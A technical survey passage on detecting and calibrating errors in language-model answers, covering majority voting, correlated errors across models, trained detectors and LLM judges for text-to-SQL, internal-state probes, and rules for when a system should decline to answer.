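### When every sample repeats the mistake

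Taking more samples and voting helps only if the right answer is the most likely one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A majority vote is right 32% of the time with five samples and 15% of the time with 25. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found this effect on most of the hard science questions it gave to small language models. Neither the share of samples that agreed nor the token entropy could show which questions to exclude from voting.

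Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested agreement as a confidence score using 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, which is now old. Each question had 50 samples. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the results for three setups were:

| Model | Average agreement | Majority answer right | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
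|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 79% | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 77% | 48% |

The largest model gave the most consistent answers across repeated samples but had the lowest accuracy. Its high-agreement answers were right 52% of the time, hardly better than the 48% for all its answers. The samples came from 53 students who wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model version. When Ding repeated the comparison with fixed model versions on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 again gave more consistent answers than the smaller model but was no more accurate.

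The samples agreed on a letter partly because of its position among the options. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, as Althoubi notes.

Reasoning makes models more accurate, but it also makes their remaining errors more alike. Althoubi tested this with Qwen3, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. For each problem with $n$ wrong samples, of which $n_a$ give the wrong answer $a$, the chance that two of them coincide is

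$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

If four of eight samples are wrong and three of those four give the answer "12", $C$ is (3 × 2)/(4 × 3), or 0.5. Turning reasoning on raised the average $C$ over problems in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five question sets. For the larger model, the average rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on mathematics problems and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA Diamond. The increase remained when Althoubi used only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes.

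Voting didn't become less useful overall, because reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14%. But the samples disagree less on the remaining errors, so those errors are harder to find by looking for disagreement. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) describes an extreme case. When the leading models got a question from the law school entrance test wrong, they usually gave the same wrong answer in all five samples. For GPT-5, voting corrected only 18 of 1,037 answers.

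Token probabilities sometimes indicate uncertainty when repeated samples don't. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that the share of invented answers for which all samples had the same meaning ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on financial summaries. Semantic entropy is 0 in these cases. On six of seven data sets, token probabilities typically indicated less certainty for these invented answers than for sound ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily. The signal can also reverse. In Althoubi's tests with the smaller Qwen3, a high answer probability was a sign of a right answer with reasoning off and of a wrong one with reasoning on.

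### Different models, same mistakes

Asking different models may catch mistakes that one model repeats, depending on how often the models make the same mistakes. If five models each got 20% of four-option questions wrong, independently and with a random choice of wrong option, all five would agree on a wrong answer about four times in a million. If they all failed on the same questions and chose the same wrong option, they would agree on a wrong answer 20% of the time.

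Real models' errors are far from independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

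The random baseline exaggerates the problem somewhat, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong options attracts 70% of wrong answers and the others 15% each, two unrelated models would choose the same wrong option on 53.5% of the questions they both get wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore adjusts for how tempting each question's wrong options are. The adjustment matters for explaining why models agree, but it doesn't help a user who sees them all give the same wrong answer.

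Choosing models from different companies may not be enough to make their errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied language models that judge other models' responses, and found that their errors were about as correlated between companies as within them. Among the combinations it tested, a mixture of leading commercial models and open ones gave the most independent information and the most accurate majority vote.

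Consensus can still help when models make different errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) treats a panel's accuracy as a function of its members' individual accuracy and the overlap between their errors. Lower overlap makes the majority more accurate because the wrong votes are spread across different answers. Every model may still give the same wrong answer, and no measure of agreement can detect those cases.

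On exam questions about Colombian law, this overlap made the majority vote of fifteen models less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the vote was right 84.3% of the time and the best model 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Weaker models probably pulled the vote down too, since every vote counted equally. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but counting votes could not show which one.

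## Separate models that detect errors

An error detector is a separate model that reads a question and an answer together and estimates whether the answer is right. Voting only counts how often each answer occurs, without checking it against the question. If a user asks for flights from Los Angeles and the parser filters on `destination` in every sample, the samples agree perfectly, but comparing the question with the query still reveals the mistake. On text-to-SQL, detectors usually rank right queries above wrong ones better than the parser's own scores do. But their advantage shrinks on unfamiliar databases, and their raw scores can be as badly calibrated as the parser's.

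### Why checking can work when writing has failed

Engineers train a parser on questions paired with correct queries, so its training data contain no wrong queries. They train a detector on queries the parser actually produced, each labeled right or wrong. If most queries that filter on `destination` for a question containing "from" are wrong, the detector can learn to give that combination a low score, whether the parser gave `destination` a probability of 0.90 or 0.995.

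The detector also reads the finished query as a whole. In the flight example, the correct query B had a low probability because the parser could have written its two conditions in either order. The detector only estimates whether the finished query answers the question, so the other possible order doesn't lower B's score. The score of the long query C also doesn't fall with every extra token.

A detector can still fail because it can misinterpret an input the same way the parser did. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewing agents used the same models as the agents they checked, and did little better than chance when they only read the patch.

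### Collecting realistic mistakes

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Error Detection for Text-to-SQL Semantic Parsing*, built a detector for queries that run but return the wrong result. They first needed realistic mistakes for it to learn from. A finished parser makes few mistakes on the questions it trained on, and those few may be unlike its mistakes on a new database. The researchers therefore trained deliberately weak parsers:

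1. They split Spider's training questions into two halves with no databases in common.
2. They trained one copy of the parser on each half.
3. They ran each copy on the other half and kept up to five candidate queries per question.
4. They discarded queries that the database rejected, ran the rest and labelled each one by execution accuracy.

They did this with SmBoP, which builds queries from the bottom up, and with RESDSQL and NatSQL, which write them piece by piece. SmBoP alone produced 6,062 correct and 12,937 incorrect queries for training.

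The detector starts from CodeBERT, a language model pretrained on several programming languages. It reads the question and the query as one text and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context.

Two graph networks then add information about grammatical structure. Software turns the question into a tree that links words to their phrases and to the words they modify. It also turns the query into a syntax tree, in which `WHERE`, for example, has a branch for each condition. Each of three layers updates every node's vector using a weighted average of its neighbours' vectors, so information can pass between `origin` and "Los Angeles" through the condition that contains both. The detector averages the vectors in each tree, joins the two averages and feeds them to a small network, which outputs a score between 0 and 1.

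The detector doesn't receive a list of the database's tables and columns, because adding one made it worse in early trials. It therefore can't detect when a table has a more suitable column than the one in the query. This matters less on Spider, whose questions often mention columns by name, than it would on a company database with columns named A2 and A3.

### How many wrong queries the detector caught

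Chen and colleagues tested the detector on the fully trained parsers' answers to Spider's development questions, whose databases were new to the parsers and the detector. They compared the detector with each parser's output probability and with the spread of the parser's scores over ten passes with dropout. SmBoP has no probability for a whole query, so they approximated one by applying softmax to the scores of its final candidates.

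| | SmBoP | RESDSQL | NatSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC: output probability | 0.670 | 0.762 | 0.792 |
| AUROC: dropout | 0.792 | 0.767 | 0.762 |
| AUROC: detector, CodeBERT only | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.865 |
| AUROC: detector with graph networks | 0.817 | 0.807 | 0.869 |
| Wrong queries caught: output probability | 18.9% | 15.1% | 36.1% |
| Wrong queries caught: dropout | 25.3% | 16.2% | 33.1% |
| Wrong queries caught: detector, CodeBERT only | 33.9% | 32.1% | 60.5% |
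| Wrong queries caught: detector with graph networks | 44.4% | 37.0% | 68.1% |

The detector with graph networks caught about twice as many wrong queries as the better of the parser's scores. Of 100 queries from NatSQL, about 71 are right and 29 wrong. A threshold on the parser's probability rejects 10 of the wrong queries and 5 of the right ones, while the detector rejects 20 wrong and 9 right. The error rate among the accepted queries falls from 29% to 22% with the parser's probability and to 13% with the detector.

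The gain in AUROC was smaller, at 0.025 for SmBoP, 0.040 for RESDSQL and 0.077 for NatSQL. AUROC is the fairer comparison, because the shares of errors caught depend on the threshold. Chen and colleagues set each threshold to classify as many queries correctly as possible. Such a threshold rejects a query only if it is more likely wrong than right, so it lets through a query with a 40% chance of being wrong. An operator who thinks a wrong table is worse than a refusal would set a stricter threshold and catch more errors with any of these scores.

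Most of the graph networks' apparent benefit also comes from the threshold. With them, the detector caught 7.7 percentage points more of the wrong queries on average, but its AUROC rose by at most 0.009. It also rejected more correct queries, so it was mainly stricter. Its advantage was clearest on Spider's hardest questions.

Chen and colleagues conclude that all three parsers are overconfident, because accepting queries by their scores let through nearly all the right ones but also many wrong ones. That result depends only on how well the scores rank queries and where the thresholds lie. Halving every score and every threshold would change the parsers' calibration but not the result, so the experiment can't show whether they are overconfident. They may well be, as Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme found for other SQL parsers.

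Another test asked how many of the roughly 1,000 questions each system could answer while keeping 95% of its answers right:

| | SmBoP | RESDSQL | NatSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of the parser's own scores | 295 | 409 | 302 |
| Better of the two detectors | 520 | 462 | 441 |
| Gain | 76% | 13% | 46% |

The paper's text reports gains of 76% to 175%, but only the lower figure follows from its table. SmBoP's gain is large partly because its own scores are poor at this task. Using its approximate output probability, SmBoP could answer only eight questions at this level.

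The detector also reduced the number of questions a system would have to ask its users. In a simulation where users corrected every error the system flagged, reaching 95% accuracy took 356 interactions instead of 412 for SmBoP, 382 instead of 465 for RESDSQL, and 384 instead of 573 for NatSQL. Real users would miss some errors, so they would need more interactions.

### Learning from another parser's errors

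A detector takes only the question and the query as input, so it can check a parser it wasn't trained on. Chen and colleagues trained and tested the detector on every combination of the three parsers. The columns show the parser being tested, and the figures are AUROCs for the detector with graph networks.

| Source of the training errors | SmBoP | RESDSQL | NatSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmBoP | 0.817 | 0.807 | 0.857 |
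| RESDSQL | 0.771 | 0.807 | 0.836 |
| NatSQL | 0.782 | 0.810 | 0.869 |
| None (parser's better score) | 0.792 | 0.767 | 0.792 |

Detectors for RESDSQL and NatSQL did better than the parser's own scores, whichever parser's errors they had trained on. But for SmBoP, detectors trained on the other parsers' errors did slightly worse than its dropout score. SmBoP's errors are more varied and include wrong subqueries and set operations. The other two parsers' candidates tend to begin alike and differ in one column or operator, so training on them prepares a detector less well for SmBoP's errors.

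The detector worked better when it was trained on errors from the weak parsers. A detector trained instead on the errors that a fully trained NatSQL made on its own training questions had an AUROC of 0.838 on NatSQL, compared with 0.869 for the one trained on the weak parsers' errors. The gap was larger on the other parsers, with 0.770 compared with 0.810 on RESDSQL and 0.713 compared with 0.782 on SmBoP.

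A good detector isn't necessarily good at choosing between candidate queries. When Chen and colleagues replaced each parser's first choice with the candidate that the detector scored highest, accuracy rose only for NatSQL:

| | SmBoP | RESDSQL | NatSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser's first choice | 75.1% | 77.9% | 71.3% |
| Detector's choice among all candidates | 72.2% | 75.7% | 72.5% |
| Detector's choice only if the first scores below 0.5 | 73.7% | 77.8% | 73.9% |
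| Perfect choice | 80.5% | 86.6% | 81.1% |

The researchers attribute SmBoP's loss to its candidate queries, which differed more between the training and test questions than those of the other parsers. A more general reason is that a detector can get much of its AUROC by separating easy questions from hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between five queries for the same question. Choosing by the detector's score alone also discards the information in the parser's ranking.

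In addition to detecting errors in a query, *ErrorLLM* (2026) classifies them by type. It applies fixed rules to the query's structure and also trains a language model to output special tokens, each of which stands for one type of error. A second stage then uses the list of errors to repair the query.

### Language models as judges

A judge is a general language model that checks answers without being trained for that task. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) compared judges with cheaper scores on 800 BIRD questions about eight databases. GPT-4o-mini wrote eight queries for each question, and each method scored the most common one, which was right for 45.1% of the questions.

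The judges received the question, the query, the database's structure and BIRD's notes on the data, but not the query's result. The OpenAI judges answered yes or no, and Richardson took the probability of "yes" as the score. Claude wrote a percentage, because Anthropic doesn't reveal token probabilities.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 0.500 |
| Similarity between the question and the tables and columns used | 0.553 |
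| Share of samples with the same result | 0.613 |
| Share of samples with the same structure | 0.619 |
| Average log-probability of the tokens | 0.669 |
| Share of samples with identical text | 0.675 |
| Judge: GPT-4o-mini | 0.724 |
| Judge: GPT-4o | 0.770 |
| Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.776 |
| GPT-4o and Claude combined | 0.822 |

All three judges had higher AUROCs than the scores that take less compute, which all stayed below 0.68. The parser usually found the right tables but made mistakes in the computation. It was right on only 27.7% of questions that needed arithmetic such as a ratio or percentage. On those questions, the GPT-4o judge had an AUROC of 0.813, against 0.716 for agreement between identical samples. On queries that group rows, the judge did worse than agreement, with 0.609 against 0.651.

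The judge's advantage over agreement was largest on the simpler queries. On these, GPT-4o-mini often repeated the same wrong query in every sample, so agreement had an AUROC of only 0.638, compared with 0.755 for the judge. When Richardson added agreement between samples to the GPT-4o judge's score, AUROC fell slightly, from 0.770 to 0.754.

Using two judges, GPT-4o and Claude, helped because they made different errors. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.43. Richardson combined the scores with a logistic regression fitted on one part of the data and tested on another. The combined score had the highest AUROC and an ECE of 0.031.

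Asking the parser to review its own queries was much less useful. Richardson had GPT-4o-mini check each query, revise it if necessary and give a confidence score. Accuracy rose only from 45.1% to 46.8%. The confidence score was at least 90% for 99% of the revised queries, and it distinguished correct queries from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.637.

The study tested queries written by two old models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. The best current parsers get more than 80% of BIRD questions right, and their remaining errors may be harder to detect. GPT-4o-mini's AUROC as a judge fell from 0.724 on its own queries to 0.677 on those of GPT-4.1-mini, which was right more often. This suggests that a judge should be at least as capable as the parser it checks. Judging also beat sampling on Spider, where the GPT-4o judge reached an AUROC of 0.712, compared with 0.618 for agreement among sampled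 queries.

Models from 2025 performed similarly on another test. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) reports that the best language models detected errors with 75.16% accuracy on NL2SQL-Bugs, a set of 2,018 expert-annotated queries.

### A judge that rejected good queries

Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, examined a judge already in use at a company, GPT-4o-mini, which approved or rejected queries about a table of telecom customers. They measured its agreement with people by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.42 on 200 random queries, but only 0.04 on 234 queries mostly drawn from those the judge had flagged. In that harder set, the judge rejected 77% of the queries that people considered correct.

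About two-thirds of these false alarms occurred because the judge misinterpreted a preview of the query's result. The preview contained the legitimate codes E and z, but the judge treated only A to D as valid and rejected the query for including "invalid grades", although the question did not require excluding any. Removing the preview raised kappa to 0.37, but the judge then missed 60% of the wrong queries.

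Newer models were far better judges. Qwen3.6-27B had a kappa of 0.72 on the harder set and 0.94 on the random queries, while Claude Opus 4.7 had 0.71 and 0.93. Qwen cost about 1/300 as much per call as Claude.

Adding a weak judge to a better one gave worse results. GPT-5.4-mini alone had a kappa of 0.63 on the harder set. Kappa fell to 0.57 when a query was rejected only if both GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-4o-mini rejected it, and to 0.07 when it was rejected if either did. The two disagreed on 154 queries, and GPT-5.4-mini was right on 142. Richardson's two judges, by contrast, were about equally good, and the regression could set their weights.

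The judges also helped find mistakes in the reference queries. Liu and colleagues identified 27 probable mistakes among 106 reference queries about BIRD's financial database, and an independent annotator confirmed 23. Jin and Zhu's audit of BIRD had found a higher rate. Faulty references make a good detector look worse than it is, and a detector trained on labels based on them learns some of their mistakes.

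### Trained detectors on new databases

A trained detector can be much smaller than a judge and so need less compute, but it may work less well on databases it wasn't trained on. Richardson trained four detectors on 6,400 labelled BIRD queries from eight databases. To see how they did on new databases, he trained them on seven and tested them on the eighth, repeating this until each database had been the test set once.

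| Detector | AUROC, familiar databases | AUROC, new databases |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using text features, token probability and agreement | 0.768 | 0.661 |
| ModernBERT, a small language model | 0.785 | 0.670 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 0.766 | 0.659 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 0.798 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4o as a judge, untrained | | 0.710 |

All four detectors' scores fell by more than 0.1 on new databases, to about the level of simple agreement between samples. Part of the drop may come from how the scores were averaged. GPT-4o, which was not trained on any of these labels, scored 0.770 on all the questions pooled but 0.710 when averaged over databases. Even so, it scored higher on every database than both fine-tuned detectors that Richardson compared with it.

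Adding other kinds of training data helped little. Twenty Spider databases raised the smaller Qwen's AUROC on new databases from 0.659 to 0.682. Training it to imitate a strong judge's written reasoning lowered the AUROC to 0.564.

Chen and colleagues' detector did work on new databases, with AUROCs above 0.8. It had about three times as many training queries as Richardson's, from many more databases, and its training and test databases both used plain English names. Richardson had only eight databases from BIRD, which are harder. A company that uses a fixed set of databases can therefore train a detector on its own past queries, but should not assume the detector will work on a database added later.

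### Reading a model's internal states

Some detectors use the model's internal states instead of its text. Each layer of a language model computes a vector for every token, and a classifier called a probe can use these vectors to predict whether the answer is right. Probes require access to these vectors, which the owners of commercial models rarely provide.

Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tested probes on agents that could take up to ten steps to solve a task with shell commands, SQL queries or Python code. Their best-performing probe takes the last layer's vector at the end of each action and averages these vectors over the attempt. It compresses the average to 64 numbers and predicts success by logistic regression, and Platt scaling then corrects the score. For the SQL tasks, which came from Spider, the AUROCs were:

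| | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.624 | 0.702 | 0.454 |
| 48 features of the token probabilities | 0.743 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Probe | 0.842 | 0.837 | 0.788 |

On the other tasks, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.81. Its ECE was often higher than that of the average token probability, but that comparison is misleading because a score can have a low ECE and still barely separate correct outputs from errors. On DeepSeek's Python tasks, the token probability had an ECE of 0.002 after calibration, compared with 0.040 for the probe. But the token probability's AUROC was 0.52 and its Brier score was 0.230, almost exactly what one would get by always giving the success rate, 35.6%, as the confidence. The probe had a better Brier score, 0.179.

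These results compare the probe only with scores based on token probabilities. A detector that also takes the text as input might already have much of the information the probe uses. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It measured how much adding internal states improved a strong baseline that combined the prompt, the answer's wording, token probabilities and agreement between samples.

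One task was to recall the catalogue numbers of known security weaknesses and attack techniques, where an error meant inventing a number. Adding internal states to a text-based detector raised AUROC by only 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. Qwen's score had little room to improve, because a detector given only the catalogue number already reached 0.983. On multiple-choice questions about security, the gains were 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama, though Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the baseline included its full response. A probe that does well alone can therefore add little to a detector that uses the text.

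### What a model learns about its own accuracy

A probe trained on right and wrong answers doesn't necessarily learn to recognize truth. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026), ten open models learned to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics. The researchers trained a small add-on to each model together with a probe on its last layer.

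They compared the predictions with two quantities. Accuracy was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Output consistency measured how concentrated the model's probabilities were, whichever option they favoured:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities over the $M$ options. Suppose a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97 and each of the three others 0.01. Its accuracy on this question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

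Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy. After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73, but whether they tracked accuracy or consistency more closely depended on the questions. For Qwen3.5-9B on new medical topics, the predictions correlated more with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), so the probe gave high confidence to many questions that the model consistently answered wrong. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, the predictions correlated more with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

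The same models that predicted their accuracy on arithmetic predicted their consistency instead when Yax and colleagues tested them on science and medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training data. The models learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy only later.

A probe in the middle of the network still tracked consistency but mostly no longer tracked accuracy. The consistency signal is therefore present before the model computes its final probabilities. The model seems to track accuracy by having learned which familiar kinds of question it tends to get wrong, which an outside observer could also learn from its record.

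Yax and colleagues plausibly attribute the limit to models having no direct access to the truth. If a false statement appeared often enough in the training text, a model may be as confident in it as in a true one, and such errors may be undetectable from the model's internals. They tested fairly small models on multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, so larger models that write out their reasoning may behave differently. Richardson's trained detectors fit the same pattern, since on new databases they did about as well as checking agreement between samples.

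### Calibrators that follow a whole attempt

An agent's last step may look confident even if the attempt went wrong much earlier. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, therefore use token probabilities from every step. The 48 features in the comparison with probes above come from their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration. The features describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, how high it is at the start and end, and how long the attempt is. Logistic regression combines them into one score.

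On GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, the version that selects the most useful features had an AUROC of 0.706, compared with 0.593 for the agent's stated confidence. ECE fell from 0.454 to 0.102. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, ECE fell from 0.656 to 0.031, but AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. Most of the improvement there came from lowering confidence overall.

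*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained an agent, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at each step how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. The agent carried out household tasks in the text game ALFWorld and was rewarded for accurate confidence, with a reward similar to RLCR's. Across four versions of the reward, ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. Much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%.

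Discrimination improved too, with AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. But when Hathidara compared only attempts at the same task, AUROC did not reliably improve on the original 0.606. The agent had learned which tasks it tended to fail, but not which attempts were going wrong. An operator could use such a score to decide which tasks to give the agent, but it would be less useful for deciding when to interrupt an attempt. In TextWorld, another text game, training did raise AUROC among attempts at the same task, by 0.07 over the first three steps.

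A record of a model's results on past tasks can provide similar information without training. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) estimates a model's chance of success from its results on similar tasks. Another model's record usually works almost as well, but it fails where the two models make different errors.

### Detectors need calibration too

A detector's raw score is rarely a reliable probability, and one reason is the mix of right and wrong answers in its training data. Only 32% of the SmBoP queries that Chen and colleagues used for training were right, because they came from weak parsers and included up to five candidates per question. The finished parser's first choices were right 75% of the time. Suppose the detector's scores are perfectly calibrated on the training mix, and that right queries look the same in both settings, as do wrong ones. When the share of right queries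 changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the true probability $q$ for a query with score $s$ follows from

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

For $s = 0.5$, $\pi = 0.32$ and $\pi' = 0.75$, the right side is about 6.4, so $q$ is 0.86. The answer to a query with a score of 0.5 would then very likely be right. The ranking stays the same, so the problem does not affect AUROC.

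Untrained judges can instead be overconfident, as GPT-4o and Claude were in Richardson's experiment. Their raw scores had ECEs of 0.319 and 0.210, respectively. Fitting the combined score to marked answers brought its ECE down to 0.031.

A calibrator fitted on one kind of task may give inaccurate probabilities on another, even if it still ranks answers equally well. Zhang and colleagues fitted their calibrator on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and applied it unchanged to Humanity's Last Exam. Its AUROC was 0.645, the same as that of a calibrator fitted on the exam itself, but its ECE was 0.504 instead of 0.031. The agent probably succeeded much less often on the exam, and the calibrator had no data from the exam to adjust for this. A calibrator fitted on seven sets of questions did better on GAIA, a test of planning and tool use that was not among them. Its ECE was better than that of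 a calibrator fitted on GAIA itself (0.118 against 0.142), but its AUROC was worse (0.647 against 0.686).

The marked answers must also include the kinds of error that will occur in use. In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, Lee (2026) built an SQL agent with strict automatic checks and fitted a confidence model to the answers that passed them. On the final test, the confidence model did worse than the hand-written rule it replaced, with an ECE of 0.337 against 0.189. Of the agent's 37 answers, all 24 to questions the database could answer were right, and all 13 to ambiguous or unanswerable questions were wrong. The confidence model had trained only on answerable questions, so it had not learned to assign low confidence when the agent should have declined to answer or asked the user to clarify.

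## Deciding when a system should decline to answer

The best rule for when a system should decline to answer weighs the harm of a wrong answer against the harm of no answer, but it works only if the confidence score is a trustworthy probability. If it isn't, an operator can set the confidence threshold using answers already marked right or wrong, and can even get a statistical guarantee, though it covers only the errors caught in marking.

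### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and declining costs $d$, for example because a person has to answer instead. If an answer is right with probability $p$, giving it costs $1-p$ on average. The system should therefore answer only if

$$1-p \le d, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p \ge 1-d.$$

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a wrong answer costs five times as much as passing the question to a person, $d$ is 0.2 and the system should answer only when it is at least 80% sure.

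C. K. Chow derived this rule for pattern-recognition machines in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Chow had already given separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings in a 1957 paper on machines that read printed characters.

The rule only needs the score to be on the correct side of the threshold. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, at $d = 0.2$ it makes no difference whether $p$ is 0.88 or 0.96. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

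### What an overconfident score costs

Suppose a company's text-to-SQL parser gets 1,000 questions a day. A wrong table costs the company $50 on average, and an analyst can answer a question correctly for $10, so the threshold is again 0.8. The questions are of three kinds:

| Kind of question | Number | Parser's score | Actually right | Cost if the parser answers | Cost if the analyst answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
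| One table | 500 | 0.98 | 96% | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Two joined tables | 300 | 0.93 | 85% | $2,250 | $3,000 |
| Calculations over several tables | 200 | 0.88 | 55% | $4,500 | $2,000 |

The parser's scores are overconfident and all above 0.8, so it answers everything, at a cost of $7,750 a day. With calibrated scores of 0.96, 0.85 and 0.55, it would pass the 200 calculations to the analyst, and the total would be $5,250 a day, which is $2,500 less.

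The parser's scores rank the three kinds of question correctly, and a threshold of 0.90 would have given the right decisions, but nobody could have known that without marking some answers. Calibrated scores also make it easy to adjust the threshold when costs change. If the analyst's price falls to $5, the threshold on those scores becomes 0.9, and the parser should answer only the single-table questions.

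But calibration is of little use without good ranking. Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, asked language models 2,000 questions about tables from Wikipedia. GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 99.5%, but its accuracy was 76.2% and its AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. At the company's prices, GPT-4o would answer nearly every question at an average cost of $11.90, more than the $10 the analyst charges.

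For Llama-3.3-70B, recalibration cut ECE from 0.315 to below 0.05 but left AUROC at 0.518, where 0.5 is chance. The model was right 69% of the time, so nearly all its corrected scores would be close to 0.69, and the system would pass every question to the analyst. That costs less than letting the model answer, but the company would get no benefit from having the model.

Voss got a more useful signal by giving the model the same table in four text formats and checking whether the answers agreed, which raised Llama's AUROC to 0.737. Accuracy was above 85% when all four answers agreed and below 40% when fewer than three did. At a threshold of 0.8, the system could therefore answer whenever all four agree.

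### Reading a risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows which combinations of coverage and error rate a score makes possible. Coverage is on the horizontal axis and selective risk on the vertical one. The company's parser gives these three points:

| Threshold on the parser's score | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% | 20 | 4.0% |
| 0.90 | 80% | 65 | 8.1% |
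| 0.85 | 100% | 155 | 15.5% |

The right end of the curve shows the error rate of a system that never declines. A score that can't distinguish errors from correct answers gives a flat line at that height. With a perfect ranking, the error rate stays at zero until coverage equals the model's accuracy, here 84.5%, and then rises. An operator who can accept an error rate of 10% finds where the curve reaches 10% and reads off the coverage, which is about 84% in this example. The system could reach that coverage by answering a random fifth of the calculations. The left end of a measured curve is unreliable because it is based on few answers.

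*Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) summarizes the curve by the area under it. A smaller area is better, but the area includes levels of coverage that nobody would use, and a more accurate model gets a smaller area even if its confidence score ranks answers no better.

Chow's rule gives the best point on the curve. Reducing coverage from 100% to 80% avoids 90 errors by declining 200 questions, or 0.45 errors per question. Declining the next 300 avoids only 0.15 errors per question. At $d = 0.2$, declining is worthwhile only if it avoids more than 0.2 errors per question, so the best coverage is 80%. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the same relation as a slope. When errors are plotted against declined questions, both as shares of all questions, the steepness at each point equals the probability of error above which the system declines. This threshold falls as the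 system declines more questions, so the first refusals avoid the most errors.

The curve depends only on how the scores rank answers, so an operator can't use it to predict how often answers scored 0.9 will be right next month, when users may ask harder questions. It also varies by chance with the sample of answers, so a threshold that just meets a 10% target on a few hundred marked answers will often miss it on new ones.

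### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a method for choosing the threshold with a guarantee. For a parser that can decline, it has five steps:

1. **Calibration set.** Collect $n$ questions that played no part in training, drawn in the same way as future questions, and mark the parser's answer to each.
2. **Loss.** For question $i$ and threshold $\lambda$, let the loss $L_i(\lambda)$ be 1 if the parser answers and is wrong. Let it be 0 if the parser is right or declines.
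3. **Average.** For each threshold, compute the average loss $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ over the calibration set.
4. **Threshold.** Decide on a tolerable rate $\alpha$ and take the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

5. **Use.** Apply this threshold, $\hat\lambda$, to new questions. If no threshold satisfies the condition, decline everything.

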